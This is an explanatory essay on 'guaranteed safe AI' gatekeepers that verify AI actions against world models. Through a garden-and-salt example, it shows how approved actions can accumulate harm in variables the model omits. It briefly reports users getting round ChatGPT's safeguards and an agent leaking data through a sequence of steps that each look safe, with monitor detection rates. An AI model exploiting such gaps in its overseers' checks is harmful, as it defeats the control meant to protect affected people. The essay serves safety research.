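# How the effects of verified AI actions build up in variables the world model leaves out

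## How a gatekeeper approves an action

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by proof. The AI system proposes an action, and a separate procedure allows it only after proving that it is safe, or that the chance of harm stays below an agreed figure. The proof covers only a mathematical description of the world. If that description leaves out a quantity that the actions change, such as public trust or the level of an aquifer, every proof can be correct while each approved action moves that quantity a little further, until it reaches a harmful level.

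*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. It argues that testing can't rule out unsafe behaviour, since testers may simply fail to find it. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The paper proposes that AI developers meet the standard society already sets for aircraft and nuclear plants, which is a quantitative argument for safety with its assumptions written down so that regulators can challenge them.

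### State, action, transition and horizon

Suppose an AI system waters a garden bed. The *state* is everything the mathematical description records about the world at one moment, which here is only the number of litres of water in the soil each evening before watering. The *action* is the amount of water the system pours. The *transition* is the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state. Sun and roots take between 2 and 5 litres a day, so if the bed holds 18 litres tonight and the system pours 6, it will hold between 19 and 22 tomorrow evening. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the analysis covers, which might be one evening, a week, or forever.

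### One action, from proposal to certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues build their scheme from three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how actions change the parts of the world it represents. The *safety specification* formally states, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves that an action meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

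Suppose the specification for the garden requires the bed to hold between 10 and 30 litres every evening. The system proposes to pour 6 litres. The world model predicts 19 to 22 litres for tomorrow, the verifier confirms that the whole range lies between 10 and 30, and the valve opens. If the system had proposed 15 litres, the range would have been 28 to 31, and the valve would have stayed shut. Any loss of 3 litres or more would still have kept the bed within bounds, but the verifier has to cover the worst case that the model allows.

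A *gatekeeper* is the whole arrangement that stands between the proposal and the valve. The term comes from Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When the verifier approves an action, it issues a *certificate*, a record that lets someone else confirm the answer without repeating the search for it. Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one, which can be very hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. *Safeguarded AI* therefore proposes letting powerful and opaque AI do the searching, possibly with the same model that the gatekeeper controls, and trusting only the small checker.

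Another example from the 2024 paper is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, and the verifier must show that each order's risk stays below a conservative bound.

There is no forecast for the garden, only a range of 2 to 5 litres, and nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities within that range. This is called Knightian uncertainty. A world model can represent it as a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for each one.

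Dalrymple and colleagues think nobody can model human beings both legibly and accurately, so they propose treating them the same way, by listing a class of things a person might do and verifying against all of them. Their formal definition of a world model allows this. It uses a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a set *O* of observations the system can make. A world model is a function *m* that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set has only one member, the uncertainty is the ordinary probabilistic kind, but if it has several, the model also leaves open which distribution is right.

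A *policy*, written π, is a rule that chooses the next action from everything the system has observed and done so far. The specification is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*) of a policy and a world model, for instance the probability that the policy breaks a rule in that model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. Because ψ takes only π and *m* as inputs, the real world enters the calculation only through what *m* captures of it.

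The strength of a certificate depends on the quality of each component, which the paper grades. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and causal models that experts have audited, to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Roughly, this means that the simplified model accounts for everything the detailed one can do.

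### One action, a finite plan, a policy for all time

The smallest task for a gatekeeper is to approve a single action, such as tonight's watering. The verifier checks one step ahead from a state the system has just measured, and tomorrow it starts again from a new measurement. But a safe next state can still lead to an unsafe one. For example, a lorry that is on the road but going too fast for the coming bend passes a one-step check.

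A plan fixes several actions in advance. Suppose the garden system proposes to pour 4 litres every evening whatever the weather. The first pouring passes easily when checked alone, since it takes the bed from 18 litres to between 17 and 20. But after *t* evenings the bed may hold anything from 18 − *t* to 18 + 2*t* litres, because the possible errors add up and no reading corrects them. A six-evening plan passes, but the verifier must refuse a seven-evening plan because the upper end of the range reaches 32 litres.

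A policy can do better because it reacts. Under the rule "top the bed up to 20 litres every evening", the next reading lies between 15 and 18 litres whatever the weather. This interval is the certificate. The checker only needs to confirm that tonight's 18 litres lie inside it, that the rule leads from any reading inside it to another inside it, and that it fits between 10 and 30. None of these checks depends on the number of days, so the proof holds for all time. For systems too complicated for this arithmetic, control engineers use more elaborate objects that work in a similar way, such as barrier certificates.

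Few people would want to rely on a proof that covers all future time, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the operator deploy the system for a limited period. It then shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The shorter period also makes the proof easier, because the verifier has fewer steps to cover. Dalrymple adds a backup policy that is worse at the task but safe in a wider variety of situations, and it takes over whenever verification of the main policy fails.

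Another reason to keep horizons short is that the chance of a model error grows with the number of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, one should expect it to do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% after a hundred steps and 37% after a thousand, and for any fixed ε above zero it approaches zero as the horizon grows. They offer the formula as a very simple example, but it shows that a flawless proof over a long horizon can rest on a model too unreliable to trust for that long.

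### What exists in 2026

Engineers have built parts of this. They write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, they know or can control the operating environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use shielding, a small-scale form of gatekeeping in which a verifier blocks unsafe actions while a system learns or runs. But Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods of this type either assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require full knowledge of the environment's dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. He writes that such assumptions fail in open-ended settings.

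ARIA put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and aimed to demonstrate a complete gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain. The candidates were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Nine teams started work on applications in 2025. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them, one working on automated business processes and the other on coordinating the electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries of a future British grid. The second team said it took on the work because operators had refused to adopt learning systems that came without safety guarantees.

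In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme, which was meant to train the specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the needed skills to arrive without a dedicated effort. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems in 2026, though the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. By then, the first-round team working on supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of their processes. This is the world-model stage of the work, still some way from a gatekeeper that approves shipments.

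Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and turns the programme towards general tools for proof, with cybersecurity as a first application. Control of physical systems remains a later goal, and the programme ends in 2027. The call for proposals that opened in September 2026, on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, asks for security software with machine-checked proofs. Proofs about software have a good record. Ammann cites an operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attack by hired testers on a real helicopter, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports AI-assisted proofs for parts of an encrypted messaging protocol. These proofs cover what code does, whereas a gatekeeper needs proofs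 about what an action does to the world outside the computer.

ARIA's documents report no working gatekeeper, in a narrow engineering domain or elsewhere, though a company could be running one without saying so publicly. ARIA stopped funding the full demonstration before anyone had carried it out, but none of its stated reasons was a finding that the idea fails. The partial successes, however, all come from domains where engineers could list in advance what mattered. For systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may not be able to write accurate enough world models by hand. They propose that machines learn the models instead, though whether that can work is disputed.

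### What the world model has to contain

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI sets a standard for the world model's coverage. They write that every potential future effect of the AI system or its environment "should be modelled" if it is "relevant to the safety specification". Where feasible, they add, the world model should also err on the side of caution by overapproximating these effects. This means allowing for every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, as the garden model does when it covers any daily loss from 2 to 5 litres.

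A page later, a second statement seems to weaken the first. The world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", because the adequate level of detail "depends on the safety specification and the AI system's context of use".

The two are compatible because the world model needs to include only relevant details, and the colour of the watering can is not one of them. But a detail is relevant if it matters to the specification, and the specification can refer only to what the world model represents. Someone therefore has to decide what matters before there is anything formal that could reveal an omission. The risk is familiar from AI systems that learn their own world models, where a model can be good enough for the task but not for safety. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of that field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), observes that two histories can look the same to a model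 that predicts reward yet differ in a variable that the system needs in order to choose the safe action.

Tap water contains a little dissolved salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates. The garden's state is only the number of litres of water, so the specification cannot refer to salt. The transition rule has no term for it, and the evening reading does not measure it. Yet the policy of topping up to 20 litres has a valid certificate for all time. What happens to the salt, and to any other effect that the state leaves out?

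## What it means for a variable to be omitted

The salt builds up in the soil while the certificate stays valid. To see how both can be true, it helps to write the garden down twice, first as it really behaves and then as the world model describes it. Let *x* be the litres of water in the soil, *z* the grams of salt, and *a* the litres that the system pours tonight. Tomorrow evening's values are

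*x′* = *f*(*x*, *z*, *a*)

*z′* = *g*(*x*, *z*, *a*)

Both rules contain all three quantities because salt and water may affect each other. The weather matters too, but including it would only turn single values into ranges, so the notation leaves it out. The world model has one rule, *m*(*x*, *a*), which gives the set of water levels the model allows for tomorrow. This set is the same however salty the soil is.

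An *omitted variable* is a real quantity that actions change but the world model's state doesn't include. A variable *z* is missing from the state if two real situations can have the same state *x* but different values of *z*. For example, two garden beds may each hold 18 litres of water, though one was dug last week and the other has been watered from the tap for ten years. The model represents both with the same state, so the gatekeeper has to treat them alike.

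The state can also include a quantity without naming it. Suppose each litre of tap water adds 0.3 grams of salt, the salt never leaves, and the state includes the total litres ever poured. That total then determines how much salt has been added, so a specification could limit the salt without mentioning it.

### Three conditions for the failure

Most variables that a world model leaves out do no harm. An omitted variable can make a series of approved actions harmful only if the actions change it, the change persists, and the variable matters.

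Actions change *z* if *g* gives different results for different actions. Pouring 4 litres adds 1.2 grams of salt, and pouring nothing adds none. Delgrange describes a model gap that doesn't meet this condition. A warehouse delivery robot has learned to regard a rarely used shortcut as safe, though forklifts it has never seen drive there. The robot's trips don't attract more forklifts, so the hundredth trip is no riskier than the first.

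A variable keeps the change if, without further action, its value tomorrow is close to its value today. Salt stays in the soil until someone flushes it out, whereas the hiss of the valve stops when the valve closes. How close the two values must be depends on how often the system acts. An effect that fades within a week will be gone before a monthly system acts again, but it will accumulate if the system acts every minute.

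Finally, *z* matters if it has a *limit*, a level at which harm begins. The number of times the valve has opened rises with every watering and never falls, but a high count harms nobody unless the valve wears out.

An omission can also do harm in one step. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot that delivers freshly printed 3D parts to a worker and whose model leaves out temperature. A human teacher shows it how to apply coolant to a hot part before delivering it. In the robot's model, the coolant only makes the part wet, so applying it seems unnecessary and the best plan is to deliver the part while it is still hot. This is dangerous even though heat doesn't build up from one part to the next.

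Sharma and colleagues observe in the same paper that when a model leaves out a feature, the feature is missing from both the conditions an action requires and the action's effects. In their setting, actions have certain outcomes and the goal doesn't involve the missing feature, so the incomplete model can be more permissive than the complete one but never stricter. A gatekeeper with this kind of gap would err towards approval.

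### When a simplified model is sound

Every usable world model simplifies. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state can make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find, possibly at the cost of accuracy. They also give an exact condition for a simplification that a verifier can trust, which they call a *sound abstraction*. It involves the real states with their dynamics *F*, a set of abstract states with dynamics *G*, and a relation α that links each real state to the abstract states that describe it. With letters changed to avoid a clash with those above, the condition is

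*F* ∘ α ⪯ α ∘ *G*

Each side reads from left to right. On the left, the world takes a step and then we translate the result into the abstract description. On the right, we translate first and then the model takes a step. The sign ⪯ means the right side must allow every outcome that is possible on the left, and it may allow more.

In the garden, translating means forgetting the salt, so α turns the pair (*x*, *z*) into *x*. For any action *a*, the condition becomes

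*f*(*x*, *z*, *a*) ∈ *m*(*x*, *a*) for every *x* and every *z* that can occur

This means tomorrow's real water level must lie in the model's range however much salt the soil contains. Since *z* appears only on the left, the same range has to cover both fresh and salty soil.

### The feedback case

In the *feedback case*, the omitted variable eventually changes the tracked variables. Salt makes it harder for roots to draw water, so after some years the bed might lose only 1 litre on a cool day, although the lowest loss the model allows is 2 litres.

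The policy of topping up to 20 litres still happens to meet the specification. The next reading is 19, which is outside the certificate's interval of 15 to 18 but well within the specification's 10 to 30. A policy of topping up to 32 litres also has a valid certificate for all time, because in the model all its readings from the second evening on lie between 27 and 30. In the salty bed, however, the reading is 31, which breaks the specification.

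The model was sound for the amounts of salt present when the engineers measured the daily loss, but it later became unsound because of waterings that the verifier had approved using it. More thorough testing in the first year would only have increased confidence in the model. Feedback doesn't always make a model unsound, however. If the engineers had allowed for any loss from 0 to 5 litres, the model would have covered the salty bed without including salt as a variable, although the verifier would have rejected the 32-litre policy from the start.

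Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of feedback in discussing the limits of testing. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. But if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. Every mile makes drivers more familiar with the cars, which changes the traffic the cars have to handle. They add that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume it will.

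### The no-feedback case

Now suppose the salt washes down past the roots into a neighbour's well and never affects the bed. This is the *no-feedback case*, in which the omitted variable matters in itself but never alters the tracked variables. The rule for water reduces to *x′* = *f*(*x*, *a*), and the model can be sound. The bed still holds between 10 and 30 litres every evening, as certified, but the well water becomes undrinkable.

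An example with two gardens shows why no better proof would help. Each garden holds 18 litres, but one is above a clean well and the other is above a well that is almost at its limit. If both gardens have the same policy and the same weather, tonight's evening readings match, so the system pours the same amount in both, so tomorrow's readings match too, and so on forever. Any specification written in terms of *x* is therefore met in both gardens or in neither.

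A specification could still protect the well by accident. Someone might cap the total amount of water, perhaps to save money, and so cap the salt as well. But nobody could tell from the model that the well needed such a cap.

Soundness therefore doesn't show that a model covers enough. A model of the water in the bed could get the highest grade that Dalrymple and colleagues give any world model, with a formal proof of soundness, and still leave out the well. They also require the model to cover everything relevant to the specification, but this would not catch the omission, because the specification doesn't mention the well.

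Repeated checks against reality have the same limit. Delgrange regards abstraction as a contract between a learned world model and the real environment, and wants agents to keep estimating how far the two have diverged. In the feedback case, this estimate can eventually detect the problem, because salt makes the water readings wrong. In the no-feedback case, the readings are right every evening, so the estimated error stays at zero.

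### Similar faults with different cures

Several other faults can make a certified system do harm, and the garden can have all of them. Distinguishing them matters because they need different repairs.

Suppose a hot summer takes 6 litres a day and the model allows for at most 5. The model includes the daily loss but has the wrong number for it, and a few evening readings are enough to show the error. Salt is an omitted variable, because the model has no number for it that anyone could correct. In the feedback case, though, an omitted variable can look like a wrong parameter. When the salty bed loses only 1 litre a day, an engineer may decide that the model's lower limit should have been 1 and change it. The readings then fit again until the salt rises further.

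Random noise, such as a cloudy day, also causes prediction errors. But a cloudy day doesn't depend on earlier waterings, and a sunny day soon offsets it, whereas salt from tap water only accumulates. If an engineer widens the model's prediction range to cover this year's scatter, the range still won't account for the drift over the next ten years.

If the moisture sensor reaches only the top half of the bed, the model can still represent the water further down and estimate it from what the system has poured. This is partial observability, which the formal definition of a world model allows for. The standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the system keeps a probability for every state the world might be in. Sharma and colleagues point out that this requires a complete list of possible states, and they describe the contrast as between known unknowns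 and unknown unknowns. A specification can require that the deep soil stay moist, and the verifier can reject an action when the estimate is too uncertain. Neither is possible for salt while the state has no variable for it.

The state might also include salt, with a correct rule for how it accumulates, while the specification mentions only water. The bed still becomes salty, and the certificates are still valid. But the model already predicts the harm, so adding one line to the specification is enough to make the verifier reject actions that would cause it. If the model omits salt, no one can write that line until someone extends the model.

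Finally, a pipe may burst and flood the bed in a minute. If the model doesn't include pipes and the waterings the gatekeeper approved last year didn't contribute to the burst, it is an unforeseen event, and the usual protection is a margin of safety or an emergency shut-off. But if the burst happened because each watering wore the pipe a little thinner, the wear is an omitted variable and the burst is its feedback.

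### The frame problem and its relatives

AI researchers call the underlying difficulty the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set it out in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. One gives an object's new colour after it is painted, and the other gives its new position after it is moved. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes colour. Excluding that possibility requires a statement that moving doesn't change colour, and a similar statement for almost every other pair of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements.

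The usual solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Thielscher's *Challenges for Action Theories* describes a version that Raymond Reiter published in 1991. Reiter writes one rule for each property that lists every way the property can change, and anything not on the list leaves it unchanged. The garden's rule for water has this form, since the level rises by the amount the system pours and falls by the amount that sun and roots remove.

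When a model lists what an action changes, the implicit assumption is therefore that nothing else changes. In the feedback case, that assumption is false for water, because salt also affects the water level. The model has no rule for salt, so the assumption comes from the people who rely on the certificate and act as though the salt had not changed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". But the solutions start from a given list of properties, and choosing that list is harder. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed this by inventing a property: a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is running. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so whether most actions leave most things unchanged depends on which properties one counts. Counting properties like this makes a harmless action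 seem to have enormous effects, whereas a world model with too few variables makes an action's effects seem smaller than they are. If the model tracks only litres of water, for example, watering appears to change nothing else.

Fodor also argued that there is no way to limit in advance what might be relevant to an action's consequences. One reply is that people don't foresee everything either, so it is unfair to demand that a machine do so. Fodor answered that knowing human limits doesn't settle where to draw the line between what to consider and what to ignore. The reply is even weaker for a gatekeeper, which is meant to give stronger assurance than ordinary human judgement. Critics of classical AI add that its successes came from chess and other small worlds in which the relevant facts are fixed beforehand. Engineers have so far built parts of a gatekeeper in similar settings.

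The *ramification problem* concerns an action's indirect effects. In Thielscher's example, someone flips a switch and a light goes out. A person in the dark room walks into a chair, which falls into a television set, whose implosion sets off the fire alarm. Nobody would write all this into the description of flipping a switch. Thielscher instead adds separate causal rules and applies them one after another once the direct effect is known. The chains can be long, but the rules can only connect properties that the designer has listed. If no rule links tap water to salt, the model can't predict the effect on the well.

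Slow effects are also difficult to model because the designer has to decide where one step ends. *The Ramification Problem* (2000) suggests that a step should cover whatever happens until some agent can act again, for instance to catch the falling chair. This is sensible for quick effects like a fall, but the damage from tonight's salt comes thousands of waterings later. The model can predict that damage only if its state carries the salt forward from each evening to the next.

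The *qualification problem*, which McCarthy described in 1977, concerns the countless conditions that an action needs in order to work. A car won't start if there is a potato in its tail pipe, but drivers don't check for one. Systems that reason about actions can assume there are no such obstacles until there is evidence of one. Thielscher reports that the simplest way of making this assumption fails when an earlier action caused the obstacle, as when somebody put the potato there on purpose. In the feedback case, the system's own actions also cause the obstacle, but gradually. Salt is a ramification, or indirect effect, of every watering, and as it builds up it becomes a qualification, a condition that can stop later waterings from working. In the no-feedback case, the salt remains only a ramification, and watering continues to work.

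Thielscher calls an action's failure "miraculous" when the system has ruled out every cause it can represent. The feedback case looks like this to a system whose model lacks the variable, and the failure shows only that the system is not omniscient.

### Side effects of incomplete models

AI safety researchers have studied the same gap under the name "negative side effects". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys this work and defines negative side effects as undesired effects that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones. They arise because the agent's model and objective cover some aspects of its surroundings while its actions affect others. The survey lists the ramification and qualification problems among the reasons models are incomplete. In one example, a self-driving car that its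 makers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians drives through a puddle and soaks them.

The survey distinguishes incomplete knowledge from misaligned objectives. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The rule against hitting obstacles was exactly what users wanted, but the cars' software left out the fact that a bird will move if a car edges forward, which engineers later added. Agreement about goals would not have supplied that fact. It would not protect the well either, because the gardener and the neighbour may both want clean drinking water and still use a model that leaves out salt.

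Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether the effect is certain or only probable), observability, and exclusivity (whether the effect prevents the agent from completing its task). Several of these properties are relevant to how side effects accumulate, although they did not design the taxonomy for that purpose.

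Observability is closest to omission, since the survey says it depends on the agent's sensors and on how the agent represents the state of the world. The survey adds that an agent may observe an effect, such as a scratch on a wall, without recognising it as undesirable. Adding a salt sensor to the garden would therefore not be enough, because the agent might detect the salt and still not recognise it as undesirable.

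Exclusivity roughly matches the split between feedback and no feedback. The survey finds that effects which stop an agent from finishing its task are easier to identify, while those that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time. The match is only rough because exclusivity concerns the current task. Salty soil doesn't prevent tonight's watering, but it will make the world model's predictions less accurate some years from now.

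Reversibility is similar to the condition that *z* keeps the change, but not the same. The survey counts marks on a wall as reversible because someone can repaint it. Salt in soil is also reversible in that sense, since a gardener can flush it out, but it keeps accumulating until someone does. Accumulation depends on whether the effect fades by itself, and the taxonomy has no entry for that.

Frequency affects how fast the total salt grows. Stochasticity matters less, because the total still rises even if the salt content varies from litre to litre. Avoidability determines what a gatekeeper could do once its world model included salt. If the garden has a rain barrel, the gatekeeper can refuse tap water. If every source is salty, refusing them all would kill the plants, so someone has to decide how much salt to accept.

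Accumulation is easiest to miss when rating severity. The survey's scale runs from mild effects that "can be largely ignored" to failures serious enough to suspend the system. The salt from one evening's watering always rates at the very bottom of that scale. An engineer who grades each watering separately would be right to ignore every one, even though together they turn the well salty.

Many of the remedies in the survey miss the same variables that the model omits. Some penalise an agent for moving its surroundings away from a baseline, and others for reducing its ability to pursue other goals later. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these methods assume the agent's state is detailed enough to calculate the change. A penalty calculated from litres of water would not account for salt. For agents with a limited state, the survey describes an alternative in which a person rearranges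 the surroundings while the agent carries on unaware. A gardener could connect the valve to a rain barrel, for example, but only after noticing the salt.

All seven properties describe a single side effect, and none covers whether that effect adds to what earlier actions left behind. The survey comes closest to addressing this in its suggestions for future research, where it moves from robots to recommender and decision-support systems. It notes that their side effects "may not be immediate" and gives climate change, human health and cognitive ability as examples.

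## How approved steps add up to a harmful total

One evening's watering adds too little salt to hurt anyone. Whether ten years of watering does harm depends on how much salt each evening adds, how fast the salt leaves, and how much the soil or the well can take. The argument that a gatekeeper can approve every step of a harmful sequence has five premises:

1. The verifier certifies every action, and every certificate is correct.
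2. The certificates combine, so no sequence of approved actions breaks the specification in the world model.
3. The world model leaves out a variable *z*.
4. Each action adds to *z*, and at every level up to the limit it adds more than fades before the next action.
5. *z* has a limit, the level at which harm begins.

If all five hold, the approved actions eventually do harm even though every proof along the way is correct.

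### Do the certificates combine?

Harm sometimes results from approving actions one at a time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary, and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step looks safe, but together they leak data. The researchers ran an agent 357 times across 40 simulated office tasks and counted violations in 3% of the debugging runs and 100% of the runs that involved research and communication. These rates may be too high because the researchers labeled violations by which tools the agent used, not by what its emails contained.

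They also found that a language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones detected 53% of the violating runs, while a monitor that kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful tool it had used detected 95%. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, likewise criticises evaluations that treat each action in isolation. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found that run-time guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They rank the safety of whole plans among the most important open problems.

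In the email example, though, the missing information is the agent's own history. Once the state includes that history, a verifier can reason about the whole sequence. The usual tool for this is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that no approved action leaves. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) gives three conditions for such a set *I*. Every starting state is in *I*, every step from a state in *I* stays in *I*, and *I* contains no bad state. The first step therefore ends in *I*, and so does every later step. The garden's interval of 15 to 18 litres is an inductive invariant for the policy of topping up to 20.

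Sometimes the invariant has to mention more than the specification does. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which a dealer and two players must never all hold tokens at once. While the game is active, the dealer can pass a token to the first player. While it is inactive, the dealer can pick up new tokens. The first player can always pass a token to the second, who starts with none.

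The claim "never all three" is true but isn't an inductive invariant, because it doesn't rule out both players holding tokens in an inactive game. That position never arises, but if it did, the dealer could pick up a third token. The proof works with the stronger claim that either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has none. It now depends on whether the game is active, which wasn't part of the original claim.

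If a modeller drops that variable but keeps the model sound, the model must let the dealer pick up tokens at any time. All three can then end up holding one, so the verifier refuses. Leaving the variable out makes the gatekeeper too strict, which is the safer mistake. Salt in the no-feedback case is different because no proof about water depends on it, so leaving it out does not make the verifier refuse.

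There is also no general barrier to combining certificates. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* notes that a system described by finitely many yes-or-no variables (propositional logic) is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant. The invariant may be very hard to find, but it exists whenever the system is safe, so we can grant the second premise in full and suppose that the gatekeeper has a proof covering every sequence of approved actions for all time.

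The proof still doesn't cover salt. Its invariant is a set *I* of water levels, and in the real garden this corresponds to the set

{(*x*, *z*) : *x* is in *I*, and *z* is anything}

If the model is sound, the garden never leaves this set. But the set includes both a bed with no salt and a bed white with salt, and the proof doesn't distinguish them. The third premise, the omission of *z*, is why the combined proof doesn't cover the harm.

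### How fast the total grows

Suppose each action adds an amount *b* to *z*, and a fraction λ of *z* fades between one action and the next. Then

*z′* = (1 − λ)*z* + *b*

Let the limit be 1 and let *b* be 0.02, so that one action uses up a fiftieth of the room available. If *z* starts at zero, its value after *n* actions is the latest addition plus what remains of all the earlier ones:

*z<sub>n</sub>* = *b* + *b*(1 − λ) + … + *b*(1 − λ)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = (*b*/λ)(1 − (1 − λ)<sup>*n*</sup>)

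Without decay, the sum is simply *nb*. The outcome depends heavily on λ:

| Fraction that fades between actions (λ) | Level that *z* approaches | Action at which *z* reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, it keeps growing | 50 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 69 |
| 0.019 | 1.05 | 157 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | never |

As *z* rises, more of it fades at each step, until the loss λ*z* equals the addition *b*. This happens at *z* = *b*/λ, where the total levels off. Starting from zero, *z* therefore passes the limit *L* exactly when

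*b*/λ > *L*

A verifier whose model included *z* would reach the same condition. It would have to prove that if *z* is at most *L* before a step, it is still at most *L* afterward. In the worst case, *z* starts at *L* and the step takes it to (1 − λ)*L* + *b*, which is at most *L* only if *b*/λ is at most *L*. The verifier could therefore approve the policy for all time with λ = 0.03 but would have to refuse it with λ = 0.01, so adding this one variable to the model would be enough to separate the harmless case from the harmful one.

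The ratio *b*/λ also shows why reviewing single actions is misleading. If λ is 0.01, a reviewer who looks at one action sees an effect of 2% of the limit, but the total under the policy is heading for 200% of it. Near the threshold, a small difference in λ determines whether the total ever passes the limit. It does so at action 157 if λ is 0.019, but never if λ is 0.021. Nobody is likely to have measured λ that precisely for a variable that isn't in the model.

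The calculation treats *b* as fixed, though a search for efficient plans might favour actions with a larger *b*. It also assumes that every action pushes *z* in the same direction. If each action instead moved *z* up or down by 0.02 with equal chance, and the effects didn't fade, the moves would largely cancel. The typical distance from the starting point after *n* actions would be 0.02 × √*n*, which reaches 1 after about 2,500 actions, compared with 50 when every action pushes the same way.

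Real effects often combine random noise with a steady push. If the noise is 0.02 per action and the push is 0.002, then over the first ten actions the push contributes 0.02 and the noise typically contributes 0.06. Anyone looking at those ten actions would see only noise. But over *n* actions the push grows like *n* and the noise like √*n*, so they are equal after 100 actions, and by action 500 the push alone has reached the limit.

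### Several agents and one shared variable

Suppose ten agents, each with its own gatekeeper, water ten gardens above the same well. Each adds 0.02 per round, and λ is 0.03 per round, the value at which one agent alone never does harm. Together they add 0.2 per round, so *z* rises through 0.20, 0.39, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.94, then passes the limit in the sixth round, at 1.11. Even two agents would pass the limit, though not until round 46. For *N* agents, the condition for harm becomes *Nb*/λ > *L*.

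Adding *z* to each agent's world model doesn't necessarily help. If each model includes only the salt its own agent adds, and leaves out the salt from the other nine gardens, each verifier can prove that *z* stays below 0.67, but all ten proofs are wrong about the well.

Frenkel and colleagues mention *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a computer science method for proving that a system with several parts is safe. Each part has its own proof, which assumes something about the other parts, and someone has to show that those parts guarantee it. The safety of the whole then follows from the separate proofs. Total salt additions to the well must not exceed λ*L*, or 0.03 per round. An agent that adds 0.02 must assume that all the others together add no more than 0.01, which a single neighbour already exceeds. The method would expose this conflict at once, but only if someone knew to include salt in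 the assumptions and guarantees between the gardens.

A shared variable also undermines the usual case for redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, the combined rate is at most 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. Ten gardens that share salty groundwater don't fail independently, because salt that pushes one outside its model's predictions will probably do the same to the rest at about the same time.

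### The chance that the model is wrong

A defender of gatekeepers could reply that the (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> bound already allows for error in the world model. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 actions, the bound puts the chance that the real system meets its specification throughout at 0.37 or more. This is not reassuring, but a regulator could use it to set a shorter horizon.

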